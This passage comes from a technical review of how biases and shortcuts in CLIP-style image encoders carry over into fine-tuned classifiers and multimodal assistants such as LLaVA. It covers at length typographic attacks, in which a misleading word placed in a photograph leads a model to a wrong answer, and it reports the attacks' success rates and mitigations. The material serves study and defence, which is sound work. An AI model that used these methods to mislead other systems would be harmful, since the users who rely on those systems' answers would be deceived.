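Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested inheritance directly by training ResNet-18 networks (not CLIP models) on two versions of ImageNet, one clean and one in which some of the dog pictures carried a small yellow square. They then adapted both networks to other datasets whose training images never contained the square, and measured how often adding it to an image turned a correct classification into a wrong one. This is an encoder intervention, because the two encoders differed only in what they had learned about the square.

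When the features were frozen, the square misled classifiers built on the altered encoder more often than those built on the clean one, across a range of datasets. Full fine-tuning reduced this difference but did not remove it. Salman and colleagues then added the square at random to the new training images, so that it no longer correlated with any class. This removed the effect under full fine-tuning but not with frozen features, which matches the pattern in the table above.

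The effect that remains after full fine-tuning may be partly specific to ResNet-18. When the researchers repeated the basic experiment with other standard architectures, the cue again carried over with frozen features, but after full fine-tuning every other architecture was less affected by it than ResNet-18.

Balanced data had been enough to remove reliance on a yellow square, but it did not fully undo a more natural shortcut, a learned link between gender and age. The researchers pretrained one network to tell old faces from young ones on a skewed set of 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women, and another on 2,500 faces from each group. They then fine-tuned both on new faces. Even when the new set also had 2,500 faces from each group, the network with the skewed pretraining remained more sensitive to gender than the other, whether or not its encoder was frozen.

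Salman and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. They overlaid a chain-link pattern on test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures with no fence class. The pattern shifted predictions towards one class in networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, which has a fence class, both with frozen features and after full fine-tuning. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not show this shift, so it probably came from pretraining. This comparison is less controlled than the one with the yellow square, because the pretrained networks also learned everything else in ImageNet.

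### How much corrected data is enough?

The amount of new data helps explain why some cues persist. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pretrained one ResNet-50 to classify faces by gender and three others to recognise hats, bangs or chubbiness. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network to recognise eleven other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is the share of faces without an attribute that the network wrongly labels as having it.

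After fine-tuning on 1,024 images, the network pretrained on gender was more biased than all three controls on four of the eleven attributes. The difference disappeared with more images, at around 512 for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Removing the inherited bias took more images when the attribute was harder to see than gender and when it was strongly correlated with gender in the new data. This may be why gender continued to affect Salman and colleagues' age classifier, since age is also a subtle cue. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the two studies differ because Salman and colleagues froze layers, but Salman and colleagues' face result also appeared in fully fine-tuned networks.

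Wang and Russakovsky then changed the mix of images used for fine-tuning. They started with MoCo, an encoder trained without labels, and 1,024 faces in which women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The table shows the results of raising this share by using new images or giving existing ones more weight. A negative gap means more false positives for men. AUC is the probability that the network scores a face with the attribute above one without it.

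| Women among faces with eye bags | New images: gap | New images: AUC | Reweighting: gap | Reweighting: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.46 | 0.88 | −0.45 | 0.89 |
| 30% | −0.27 | 0.88 | −0.34 | 0.89 |
| 40% | −0.05 | 0.85 | −0.17 | 0.86 |

A fairly small correction removed much of the bias with little downside. But the original 1,024 images also contained the correlation, so part of the gap probably came from them rather than from the encoder. The evidence for inheritance comes from comparing the gender network with the controls. The table shows that better data can reduce the bias whatever its source, which is what developers usually care about.

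### Teaching CLIP to ignore misleading text

Developers can easily generate data to correct CLIP's best-known weakness by printing wrong class names on photographs. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) did this with pictures of scenes and fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to give the right labels despite the printed names. They kept the classifier's weights fixed at the values from CLIP's text encoder, so any improvement had to come from the image encoder.

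Ordinary fine-tuning would have put CLIP's other abilities at risk. In one of the same team's experiments, fine-tuning a small CLIP model on handwritten digits raised its accuracy on digits from 48.3% to 99.6%, but its accuracy on photographs of food fell from 84.0% to 41.9%. The team's method, PAINT, therefore goes only part of the way from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones:

$$
\theta_{\text{patched}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}
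$$

The developer chooses α between 0 and 1 by checking accuracy on both the new task and an old one. In the digits example, one mixture reached 97.3% on digits and kept 82.4% on food.

Ilharco and colleagues tested the patched encoder on photographs of 110 objects with misleading written notes attached. Patching raised accuracy on these photographs by 41 percentage points for ViT-L/14, a large CLIP model, and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. The object classes were not in the fine-tuning data, and the notes were real rather than computer-generated, so the encoder had learned something more general than ignoring particular words.

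Azuma and Matsui found a smaller benefit when they applied PAINT to a smaller model, ViT-B/32, with different training images. Accuracy on real photographs with misleading labels rose from 46.8% to 55.0%. On ten datasets with misleading printed words, it rose from 34.6% to 49.9%, while accuracy on the same datasets without the words fell from 61.6% to 59.6%. The words therefore lowered accuracy by 27 points before patching and by about 10 points after. Model size may partly explain the difference between the studies, since Ilharco and colleagues found that larger models were easier to patch.

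Both studies support the view that CLIP's response to text causes these errors and that training can weaken this response. *Dyslexify* instead weakens it without fine-tuning, by switching off the attention heads that pass on text, and reports competitive results.

### Backgrounds and accompanying objects

Counterexamples are harder to generate for a background or an accompanying object, so Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, tried changing the training objective instead. An object detector lists things whose absence lowers CLIP's accuracy on a class, and a person decides which of them are shortcuts. The method then adds terms to CLIP's usual loss to push different classes apart and separate each class from its shortcut.

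Despite the paper's title, they froze both of CLIP's encoders and trained only the projection layers that produce the final embeddings, which had given better accuracy in preliminary tests than changing the encoders. Their results on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut, therefore come from a method somewhere between a probe and full fine-tuning.

| Training | ResNet-50: worst group | ResNet-50: average | ViT-L/14: worst group | ViT-L/14: average |
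|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained CLIP) | 44.9% | 90.8% | 34.0% | 88.5% |
| Standard classification loss | 54.4% | 93.5% | 58.1% | 96.8% |
| CLIP's own loss | 77.1% | 81.3% | 89.7% | 97.2% |
| CLIP's loss with added terms | 77.5% | 83.2% | 90.5% | 96.9% |

The added terms improved worst-group accuracy by less than one point over CLIP's own loss, so most of the gain did not depend on them. For every method, the researchers kept the version of the model that did best on the worst group of a validation set. This choice requires images labelled by background and probably inflates the scores of all the trained models.

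The added terms made more difference to which parts of the image the network appeared to use. Yang and colleagues used Grad-CAM to highlight the regions that influenced the output, then scored how well those regions matched the bird. On the ResNet-50's worst group, the score was 0.479 before training, 0.128 after training with CLIP's own loss and 0.587 with the added terms. If these maps are right, a model can become much more accurate on the difficult cases without relying more on the bird. For the ViT, however, the two losses gave almost the same score.

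Their tests on ImageNet also had mixed results. The pretrained ResNet-50 recognised only 30.8% of baby pacifiers in pictures without a baby, and training on pacifiers and water bottles raised this to more than 90% with or without the new terms. For can openers, where the shortcut is the can, worst-group accuracy fell from 75.0% to 68.0% with CLIP's own loss, and adding the new terms didn't bring it back to 75.0%. Yang and colleagues point out that can openers vary a lot and that their metal parts look like cans, which makes the shortcut hard to separate from the core feature. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so these figures are rough.

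Results in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement* (2025) suggest that a few counterexamples can matter more than the method. The paper's comparison tables include ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP on two versions of Waterbirds.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* reports that worst-group accuracy rose from 41.6% to 70.2% when 5% of the training birds appeared on the unusual background. When none did, it rose only from 47.9% to 48.8%. Without these exceptions, the background predicts every training label, so the model can rely on it without making errors on the training data.

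### When fine-tuning creates the shortcut

Fine-tuning can also create a response to a cue, through the same gradient that can remove one. In the linear model, the encoder's response to a cue changes whenever the cue correlates with the remaining errors, even if the response started at zero. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) gives the example of an insect dataset in which every red admiral butterfly sits on a flower. A pretrained model that depended only on the insect may come to depend on the flower too.

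In CelebA hair-colour classification, the training data probably taught the model to use gender. Yang and colleagues left this dataset out of their experiments because pretrained CLIP was no less accurate on blond men, but worst-group accuracy was only 23.3% after You and colleagues' ordinary training on CelebA. However, the two teams used different set-ups, and neither result involves changing the whole encoder.

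*StarFT* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison by tracking a single CLIP model's accuracy on subgroups of images during fine-tuning on ImageNet. The fine-tuning method, FLYP, keeps CLIP's image–caption loss to preserve the model's robustness. Overall accuracy improved on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but the model still picked up spurious correlations from ImageNet. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) also lists many previously unreported shortcuts in a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, but the list was made after fine-tuning, so it can't show which shortcuts were already there.

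A researcher can tell an inherited shortcut from a new one by fine-tuning two matched encoders on each of two datasets. Only one encoder responds to the cue, and the cue predicts the label only in the biased dataset. The researcher then tests all four models on images where the cue contradicts the label. If only the two models with the responsive encoder fail, they inherited the shortcut. If only the two models trained on the biased dataset fail, fine-tuning created it. If only the responsive encoder fine-tuned on the biased dataset fails, both contributed.

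The third outcome may be common. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) analyses a simple model in which each input feature has its own weight. In this model, fine-tuning behaves as if it penalised using a new feature but not reusing a pretrained one in the same direction. A shortcut the encoder already uses therefore has an advantage over an equally predictive cue it would have to learn.

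*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, not a CLIP model, in which one attention head responds to annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. Before fine-tuning, the head responded to them in 123 images (61.5%). After the researchers fine-tuned all twelve layers, it still did so in 121 of those images, and the overall rate was 62.5%. PubMedCLIP, a fine-tuned CLIP model, also kept a response to annotations. But annotations can help predict the label in the X-ray study's data, so the response could help the model with the task it was fine-tuned on. The result also concerns one head rather than the final diagnosis, and the researchers used lower learning rates for earlier layers, which limited how much those layers could change.

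There is also no obvious single layer to repair. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on clean data with networks trained on data containing a shortcut, and measures separately how much each layer contributes to learning the shortcut and to forgetting the core feature. Both effects were spread over several layers, but earlier layers contributed more to learning the shortcut and later layers more to forgetting the core feature. Retraining only the last layers may therefore recover the core feature without removing the response to the shortcut.

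*From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent test on CLIP, found little sign that bias in the encoder predicts bias in the finished system. The study adapted 29 CLIP models to work with a frozen language model for answering questions about images and writing captions. It measured gender and skin-tone bias before and after this adaptation, in 28 combinations of measures and attributes. Bias before and bias after were not consistently strongly correlated for any measure, task or attribute. The models' representations also became more alike during training, which could explain why their initial differences mattered less.

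This result qualifies the older experiments but doesn't overturn them. Salman and colleagues changed one cue and held the rest of the pretraining fixed, while the 29 CLIP models differed in size and training data as well as in bias. The measurements were also unstable. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures of guitars. That much noise could hide a real link between an encoder's bias and that of the system built on it. Still, a developer who chooses a CLIP model by its bias score can't safely assume that the ranking will hold after further training, especially when a language model produces the final answer.

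## What does a multimodal assistant take from its image encoder?

A multimodal assistant usually takes patch tokens from its image encoder, and its language model determines how they affect the answer. Either part may cause the error when the assistant calls an apple an iPod. Researchers have investigated this by changing the user's prompt and by measuring what the encoder's outputs contain. In the open assistants they studied, the language model often did not use useful visual evidence, though the encoder may also have contributed to the errors.

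### One photograph in LLaVA-1.5

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an open assistant that connects CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, is still a common test model. Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 the photograph of the apple labelled "iPod" and asks what the object is.

LLaVA-1.5 works on images of 336 × 336 pixels. Its encoder, a 24-layer version of CLIP, cuts the photograph into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, 24 along each side, and turns each square into a patch token, for a total of 576. The encoder's layers mix information between squares, so the token for a square on the apple may also carry information about the paper label.

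LLaVA-1.5 takes the patch tokens from the encoder's second-to-last layer, where each one consists of 1,024 numbers, as *OnceSelect* (2026) describes. The projector converts each token $z_j$ into a new vector

$$
h_j=W_2\,g(W_1z_j+b_1)+b_2
$$

Training sets the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$. The function *g*, called GELU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The projector applies this formula to each square separately, so it cannot compare the apple with the label.

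Each $h_j$ has the same length as the language model's word vectors, which is 4,096 numbers in the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 and 5,120 in the larger. *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes the last step, in which the system joins the 576 image vectors to the vectors for the user's question and the language model generates its answer from the whole sequence.

Zero-shot CLIP uses only the pooled embedding, which has 768 numbers in this model, while the patch tokens have 576 × 1,024 = 589,824. CLIP also computes the pooled embedding without using the captions, so the balance between apple and word in that vector is the same whatever the user wants to know. A language model that receives the patch tokens can draw on different patches for different questions.

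It does this through attention, an operation that combines information from many tokens. Attention gives each token a weight proportional to $e^{s}$, where *s* scores how relevant the token is to the current step. Suppose $m_o$ tokens show the apple and have score $s_o$, while $m_w$ tokens show the word and have score $s_w$. Ignoring all other tokens, the apple's share of the weight is

$$
\frac{m_o e^{s_o}}{m_o e^{s_o}+m_w e^{s_w}}
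$$

If 150 apple tokens and 20 word tokens all have equal scores, the apple gets 88% of the weight. If each word token scores 3 points higher than an apple token, the apple's share falls to 27%. If a differently worded question reduces that advantage to 1 point, the share rises to 73%. The encoder's output is identical in all three cases. A real language model repeats this operation many times across its layers, so this example only illustrates how the same patch tokens could support either answer.

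CLIP's training is another reason to distinguish the pooled embedding from the patch tokens. The loss compares captions only with the pooled embedding, so it shapes the patch tokens indirectly. A written word that dominates the pooled embedding may not dominate the patch tokens.

### Frozen and trained encoders

LLaVA-1.5 is trained first on image captions and then on questions and instructions about images. This training adapts the projector and the language model but leaves CLIP's weights frozen, so the encoder keeps whatever shortcuts CLIP has. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) note in *Hidden in plain sight* that three other open families, Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, train their encoders for use in the assistant. That training may have made the encoders more or less sensitive to written words, as fine-tuning can do to a classifier.

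Some newer assistants also connect the image encoder to the language model differently. Qwen3-VL compresses its visual tokens and feeds visual information into several intermediate layers of the language model, according to *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026). For that study, researchers adapted Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5 to new data by training only the connecting parts and leaving both encoders frozen. Their choice doesn't indicate how Qwen3-VL's developers originally trained its encoder.

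### Misleading words in four kinds of question

In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024), Cheng, Xiao and colleagues ran a large early test of typographic attacks on assistants. They added a misleading word or number to images from existing datasets, then asked the assistants multiple-choice questions about the images. Their dataset, TypoD, has a base set of 1,570 images and a large set of 20,000.

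The questions cover four tasks, and each image has a wrong answer printed on it. For object recognition in ImageNet photographs, the printed answer is a random wrong class. It is a wrong colour for attribute questions, which are about an object's colour, and a wrong number for counting questions. For commonsense questions, which require knowledge of the world as well as the picture, it is one of the wrong options. The assistant has to reply with the letter of one option, so it cannot answer that the picture shows a cat with the word "dog" on it.

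The main tests used white, fully opaque text in a 15-pixel font. Cheng and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 with InstructBLIP, which extracts visual information with a set of learned queries instead of projecting every patch token. The table shows both models' accuracies on the base set.

| Task | Images | LLaVA-1.5: original | LLaVA-1.5: misleading text | InstructBLIP: original | InstructBLIP: misleading text |
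|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 500 | 97.8% | 35.6% | 97.8% | 66.4% |
| Colour | 190 | 89.5% | 59.5% | 86.8% | 59.5% |
| Counting | 380 | 74.4% | 40.0% | 84.2% | 58.4% |
| Commonsense | 500 | 88.3% | 45.7% | 83.3% | 59.4% |
| Average of tasks | | 87.3% | 45.2% | 88.0% | 60.9% |

Both assistants recognised nearly every object before text was added to the images, so the text caused most of their errors on the altered images. InstructBLIP looks more robust overall, but on the large set's counting questions it lost 46.3 points while LLaVA-1.5 lost 26.5, the reverse of their order on the base set.

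Smaller text did less harm, although LLaVA-1.5 was affected by text that hardly affected InstructBLIP. Their object recognition accuracies at different font sizes were as follows.

| Font size | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 81.2% | 97.6% |
| 6 pixels | 61.0% | 97.4% |
| 9 pixels | 47.6% | 94.8% |
| 12 pixels | 42.6% | 72.8% |
| 15 pixels | 40.0% | 62.2% |

Resolution may explain part of this difference. InstructBLIP takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, and an assistant that cannot read a word in an image is unlikely to repeat it. If so, LLaVA-1.5 did worse partly because its encoder preserved more detail.

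Fainter text also did less harm. At 20% opacity, LLaVA-1.5 was right on 97.6% of the object questions, almost the same as without text. Its accuracy fell to 86.8% at 40% opacity, 50.8% at 60% and 39.6% when the text was fully opaque. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell more gradually, from 94.8% at 20% opacity to 61.6% at full opacity. LLaVA-1.5 also did better with the word in the bottom right corner (63.4%) than near the centre (39.2%), where the word was more likely to cover or touch the object.

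These results establish only a shared failure, because they do not separate the encoder's contribution from that of the language model.

Another comparison by Cheng and colleagues suggests that the parts after the encoder affect the loss. They tested two versions of LLaVA-1.6, a later release, that start from the same CLIP model but use different language models. The version with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna lost 32.8 points on average, and the version with the 34-billion-parameter Hermes-Yi lost 16.3. The larger language model probably helped, though training may also have changed the encoder differently in the two versions. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because MiniGPT4-v2 lost only 5.5 points with a 7-billion-parameter language model and a different CLIP-family encoder.

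### Do richer captions show that CLIP's encoder is sound?

Cheng and colleagues argue that CLIP's encoder extracts both the object and the word written on it, and that zero-shot classification fails because its captions give CLIP too few ways to describe the picture. To test this, they printed a random wrong class name on each of 500 ImageNet photographs and tried two sets of captions. For a cat with "dog" written on it, the first set would be "an image of cat" and "an image of dog". The second set added one caption describing a cat with "dog" written on top of it and another describing a dog with "dog" written on top of it. The larger set raised accuracy by 30 points for a base-size CLIP model and by 58 points for a large one.

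The encoder's output was the same for both sets, so the improvement shows that the pooled embedding still held evidence of the object. But a simple model shows how little evidence this requires. Let *L* and *T* be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that stand for the true name and the printed name. Suppose the image's vector is *pL* + *qT*, where $p^2+q^2=1$, and each caption's vector points in the direction of the sum of the different names it mentions. The cosine similarities are then

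$$
\cos(\text{image},L)=p, \qquad \cos(\text{image},T)=q, \qquad \cos(\text{image},L+T)=\frac{p+q}{\sqrt{2}}
$$

If *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.8, CLIP chooses the printed word, "dog", from the first set of captions, by 0.8 to 0.6. From the second set, it chooses the caption that mentions both names, which scores 0.99. This caption beats the one that mentions only the printed name whenever *p* is more than about 0.41 times *q*, so the object can contribute less than half as much as the word and still produce a correct answer.

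The second set also lacks a caption for the reverse description, a dog with the word "cat" written on top of it. Only one of its four captions mentions both names, and that caption is always the right one, so an encoder that detected both concepts but not which was the animal and which was the writing would still pick it. In the simple model, the correct description and its reverse have exactly the same vector. Real CLIP embeddings may distinguish them, but the experiment can't show this without the reversed caption.

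Richer captions therefore gave the encoder, which still represented the object to some degree, a correct answer to choose. This does not show that the encoder is reliable for ordinary classification, where the captions name only objects and the written word can still determine the result. Writing the richer captions also requires knowing the misleading word in advance or reading it with another system.

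As further evidence, Cheng and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the picture of a cat with "dog" printed on it. The heat map highlighted the cat's face when the caption mentioned a cat, and the printed word when it mentioned a dog. They interpret this as the text guiding the image encoder's attention. However, CLIP's image encoder never receives the caption, so it processes the picture the same way each time. The map changes because Grad-CAM shows which regions raise the similarity to a chosen caption. This supports the view that both regions contribute to the embedding, but not that a better caption changes which regions the encoder attends to.

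An assistant may also attend to the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports a disconnect between where assistants direct their visual attention and whether they answer correctly. Masking the image to emphasise relevant regions, located using attention in the deeper layers, improved accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

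### Asking for a description first

Prompts provide better evidence about the assistant than captions do, because the assistant uses the patch tokens. LLaVA-1.5's encoder does not receive the prompt, so an image produces the same patch tokens whatever the user asks. If changing the prompt changes the answer, that change must arise in the language model.

Cheng and colleagues tried several prompts on the base set. The simplest asked the question and told the assistant to reply with a letter. Others told it to focus on what it could see, to describe the image before answering, or to write a description and then look for details it had missed. The table shows average results for LLaVA-1.5. The loss in the first row is the average of the four task losses, which differs slightly from the gap between the two reported averages.

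| Prompt | Original images | Misleading text | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 87.3% | 45.2% | 42.3 |
| Focus on visual aspects, then answer directly | 88.6% | 57.0% | 31.6 |
| Describe the image first | 93.4% | 69.3% | 24.1 |
| Focus on visual aspects and describe them in detail first | 92.8% | 73.1% | 19.7 |
| Describe in detail, then add missed details | 92.3% | 74.0% | 18.2 |
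| As above, "unaffected by typographic texts" | 92.0% | 78.1% | 13.9 |

Accuracy on the misleading images was almost 29 points higher with the two-step description than with the simplest prompt, though the encoder was the same. The patch tokens must therefore have contained usable evidence of the right answer for many of the images that misled LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy on the original images also rose, by 5 points, so part of the improvement probably comes from describing a picture before answering being helpful in general.

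Writing the description seems to matter more than an instruction to look carefully. The prompt that mentioned visual aspects but still required an immediate answer barely helped two of the assistants, reducing the loss from 32.8 to 32.4 points for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 and from 27.1 to 26.3 for InstructBLIP. Having them write a description first reduced the losses to 18.6 and 15.0 points.

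One likely reason is that the description becomes part of the text the language model uses for its final answer. Once the assistant has written that the picture shows a cat, it has evidence against "dog" in words as well as in patch tokens. But the researchers did not test an equally long reply on an unrelated subject, so it is unclear whether the content of the description matters or just the additional computation.

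Prompting only partly solves the problem, since even the best prompt in the table left a loss of 13.9 points, and longer replies take more time and computing power. An instruction to disregard text would also be harmful when the user wants the assistant to read a sign or a document. Cheng and colleagues included one task of this kind, in which the image contained an arithmetic problem and an unrelated number, so the assistant had to use some of the writing and ignore the rest. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 43.9% to about 16% as the font size of the unrelated number grew from 3 to 12 pixels.

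These results do not count against inheritance either, because the prompt experiments held the encoder fixed. The encoder may represent the word so strongly that the language model outputs it by default, and asking for a description may help the language model use weaker evidence of the object. In that case, both the encoder and the language model contribute to the error, and changing either could reduce it.

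### Visual evidence that the language model leaves unused

Work on other visual tasks makes it more plausible that a language model would fail to use good evidence. Fu and colleagues built assistants by connecting each of four image encoders, including CLIP, to the same language model. They trained only the projector, so the encoder in each assistant was identical to the one they tested on its own. They compared each assistant's answers with those from a direct readout, a simple procedure that solves the task from the encoder's output without a language model.

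For one task, the researchers marked a point in one picture and four candidate points in another, and asked which candidate matched. The direct readout chose the candidate whose patch token had the highest cosine similarity to that of the marked point. The only readout that needed training was the one for depth, a small network on top of the encoder that judged which of two objects was closer to the camera. The researchers also tested each assistant with a blank image to see what it would answer from the question alone. The table shows the results for CLIP.

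| Task | Direct readout | Assistant | Assistant with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match similar parts of different objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Match points in two images of one scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Find the closer object | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Match artistic styles | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Find the odd object out | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

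On every task except artistic style, the assistant did little or no better with the picture than without it. DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, had the best direct readout on five of the six tasks, but the assistant built on it did not come first on any of them. A ranking of assistants is therefore a poor guide to what their encoders contain, at least when the assistants' accuracy is close to chance.

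Fu and colleagues looked for where the information was lost. The readouts still worked on the projector's outputs and on most layers of the language model. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Response Wide Shut?*, using probes trained at several stages. The encoder and projector preserved the relevant information, and the drop came in the language model's response.

Poor wording of the questions was not the main problem either. Fu and colleagues used 1,000 examples of each task to learn extra input vectors that would serve as an ideal prompt, but accuracy improved only slightly. Cheng and colleagues' prompts had a large effect on a different kind of task. LLaVA's training includes many image captions, so its language model has learned to name objects, and a request for a description uses that ability. Comparing patch tokens across two pictures requires a less familiar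 ability, which a better prompt cannot easily supply.

Training the language model helped more. The researchers used 5,000 examples per task to adapt either the encoder, the projector or the language model, with the same number of adjustable parameters each time. On most tasks, adapting the language model gave the highest accuracy. It also reduced the assistant's habit of favouring certain answer letters whatever the picture showed. To measure this habit, they used the total variation distance between the assistant's answers and the correct ones,

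$$
\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)|
$$

where *P*(*a*) is the share of questions to which the assistant answers *a*, and *Q*(*a*) is the share for which *a* is correct. If four letters are correct equally often and the assistant always answers A, the distance is 0.75. On the task of matching points in two images, the distance was 0.494 for the original assistant, 0.500 after adapting the encoder, 0.364 after adapting the projector and 0.121 after adapting the language model.

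This is good evidence that an assistant can fail even when its encoder has the information it needs. It is weaker evidence about where a fault originates, because the best place to repair a system is not always where the problem began. The comparison with a direct readout also favors the readout, because the researchers chose a suitable calculation for each task, while the language model had to find one and its own weights had not been trained on images. The direct readout also did better than the assistant in tests of Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, so the gap is not limited to these simple assistants. *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2025) notes that large assistants also do worse at classification than smaller encoders such as CLIP.

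None of Fu and colleagues' tasks contained a misleading word. If the language model can ignore useful evidence about depth, it may also ignore useful evidence about an apple, but it could equally ignore a cue that misleads the encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied three assistants based on CLIP, switching off parts of the attention mechanism to see where the system combined information from different squares. CLIP's features already contained information that the language model could readily use, and when the researchers made those features less informative, the language model could make up for some of the loss. An encoder's weakness may therefore affect some assistants much more than others.

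### Visual errors in late 2026

Recent assistants are much more capable than LLaVA-1.5, but vision remains a weak point. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single attempt. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

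The 73% figure describes the kind of question that models got wrong, not which part of the model failed. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions by the skill they require. A wrong count of the mugs falls under visual perception whether the encoder left out the steam, the projector passed it on in a form the language model couldn't use, or the language model received the evidence and miscounted. The figure also depends on the choice of questions, since each one is based on an example that at least one model in an initial panel had failed. The benchmark was designed to measure reliability, and a model can fail a visual question without relying on a shortcut.

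Kelly and colleagues also found that additional reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols. The encoder may have discarded details, which reasoning cannot restore. An equally plausible explanation is that the details reached the language model in a form it could not use, as in Fu and colleagues' matching tasks. Distinguishing these cases requires access to the encoder's output or the ability to replace the encoder, and outside researchers have neither for the closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

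## Are assistants misled by the same written words as their encoders?

The largest test of real handwriting found that written words could mislead most of the image encoders and all twelve assistants it covered, although one assistant did much better than its encoder's score would suggest. It is harder to tell whether the same words mislead an assistant and its own encoder, because the published results give totals for each model and do not compare their answers to individual photographs.

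### Objects beside a sticky note

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They cover 660 object names and 206 words or short phrases, some from road signs. Nine people took the photographs with different phones, so the lighting, cameras and handwriting vary. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues' TypoD dataset adds printed text to existing images. A preprint, *SCAM* (2025), reported an earlier version of the study.

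Each photograph has two matched copies. For the first, the researchers covered the writing on the note with the note's own colour, leaving it blank. For the second, they digitally printed the same word on the blank note in the original ink colour. Comparing a photograph with its blank copy isolates the effect of the word, since the object, setting and note stay the same.

The team tested 99 encoders from OpenCLIP, a public collection of CLIP-family models, using zero-shot classification with two candidate names, the object and the written word. They put each name into 32 caption templates and averaged the resulting text vectors. They asked the assistants what the image showed, with the same two names as options, and required a letter as the answer. Guessing would score 50% on either test, so a model that scores well below that tends to choose the written word.

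### Which encoders follow the word?

Handwritten words lowered the encoders' accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and printed words lowered it by 36. These averages understate the problem for well-trained encoders because the full results in *SCAM* include thirteen lightly trained models whose accuracy changed by less than two points when handwriting appeared. An encoder that has not learned to recognise words cannot be misled by their meaning. One of the thirteen, a ViT-B/32 trained on about 128 million samples, scored 88.1% with blank notes and 89.8% with handwriting. OpenAI's far more heavily trained ViT-B/32 fell from 96.5% to 60.8%.

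Training data also made a large difference. The next table compares versions of one architecture, ViT-B/16. CommonPool and LAION-2B are public collections of captioned images from the web. The text filter keeps captions that overlap with ImageNet's class names, and the image filter keeps pictures that resemble ImageNet's.

| Training data | Blank note | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
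| CommonPool, text filter | 98.4% | 91.8% | 85.1% |
| CommonPool, image filter | 98.5% | 91.0% | 86.0% |
| CommonPool, basic filter | 98.6% | 90.1% | 83.0% |
| CommonPool, no filter | 98.0% | 88.7% | 81.7% |
| CommonPool, CLIP filter | 98.5% | 71.2% | 62.5% |
| LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| OpenAI's own data | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |

The blank-note scores are almost identical, so an ordinary test of object recognition would not reveal these differences. The CommonPool and LAION-2B models differ in the amount of training as well as the choice of images. The CommonPool models in the table processed about 1 billion training samples and the LAION-2B model about 34 billion, so the LAION-2B model had more opportunity to learn to read.

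Smaller patches tended to make encoders more vulnerable. ViT-B/32 divides an image into squares of 32 × 32 pixels, while the otherwise similar ViT-B/16 uses squares of 16 × 16 and so preserves finer detail. With LAION-2B as training data, accuracy on handwriting was 74.7% for ViT-B/32 and 69.2% for ViT-B/16. With OpenAI's data, it was 60.8% and 39.7%.

More detail does not necessarily cause more errors. SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, is trained to score each image–caption pair separately instead of picking out the right caption from a batch. The accuracy of one SigLIP architecture rose from 81.4% to 85.7% when its input size increased from 224 to 512 pixels.

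Westerhoff and colleagues also compared SigLIP with CLIP using two pairs of models trained on the same data. SigLIP averaged 75.8% on handwriting and CLIP 69.0%. Nearly all of the gap came from the larger pair, where SigLIP scored 73.9% and CLIP 61.4%. In the smaller pair, SigLIP scored only one point higher and lost more relative to blank notes (21 points against 18). Two pairs are too few to show how much the training method matters.

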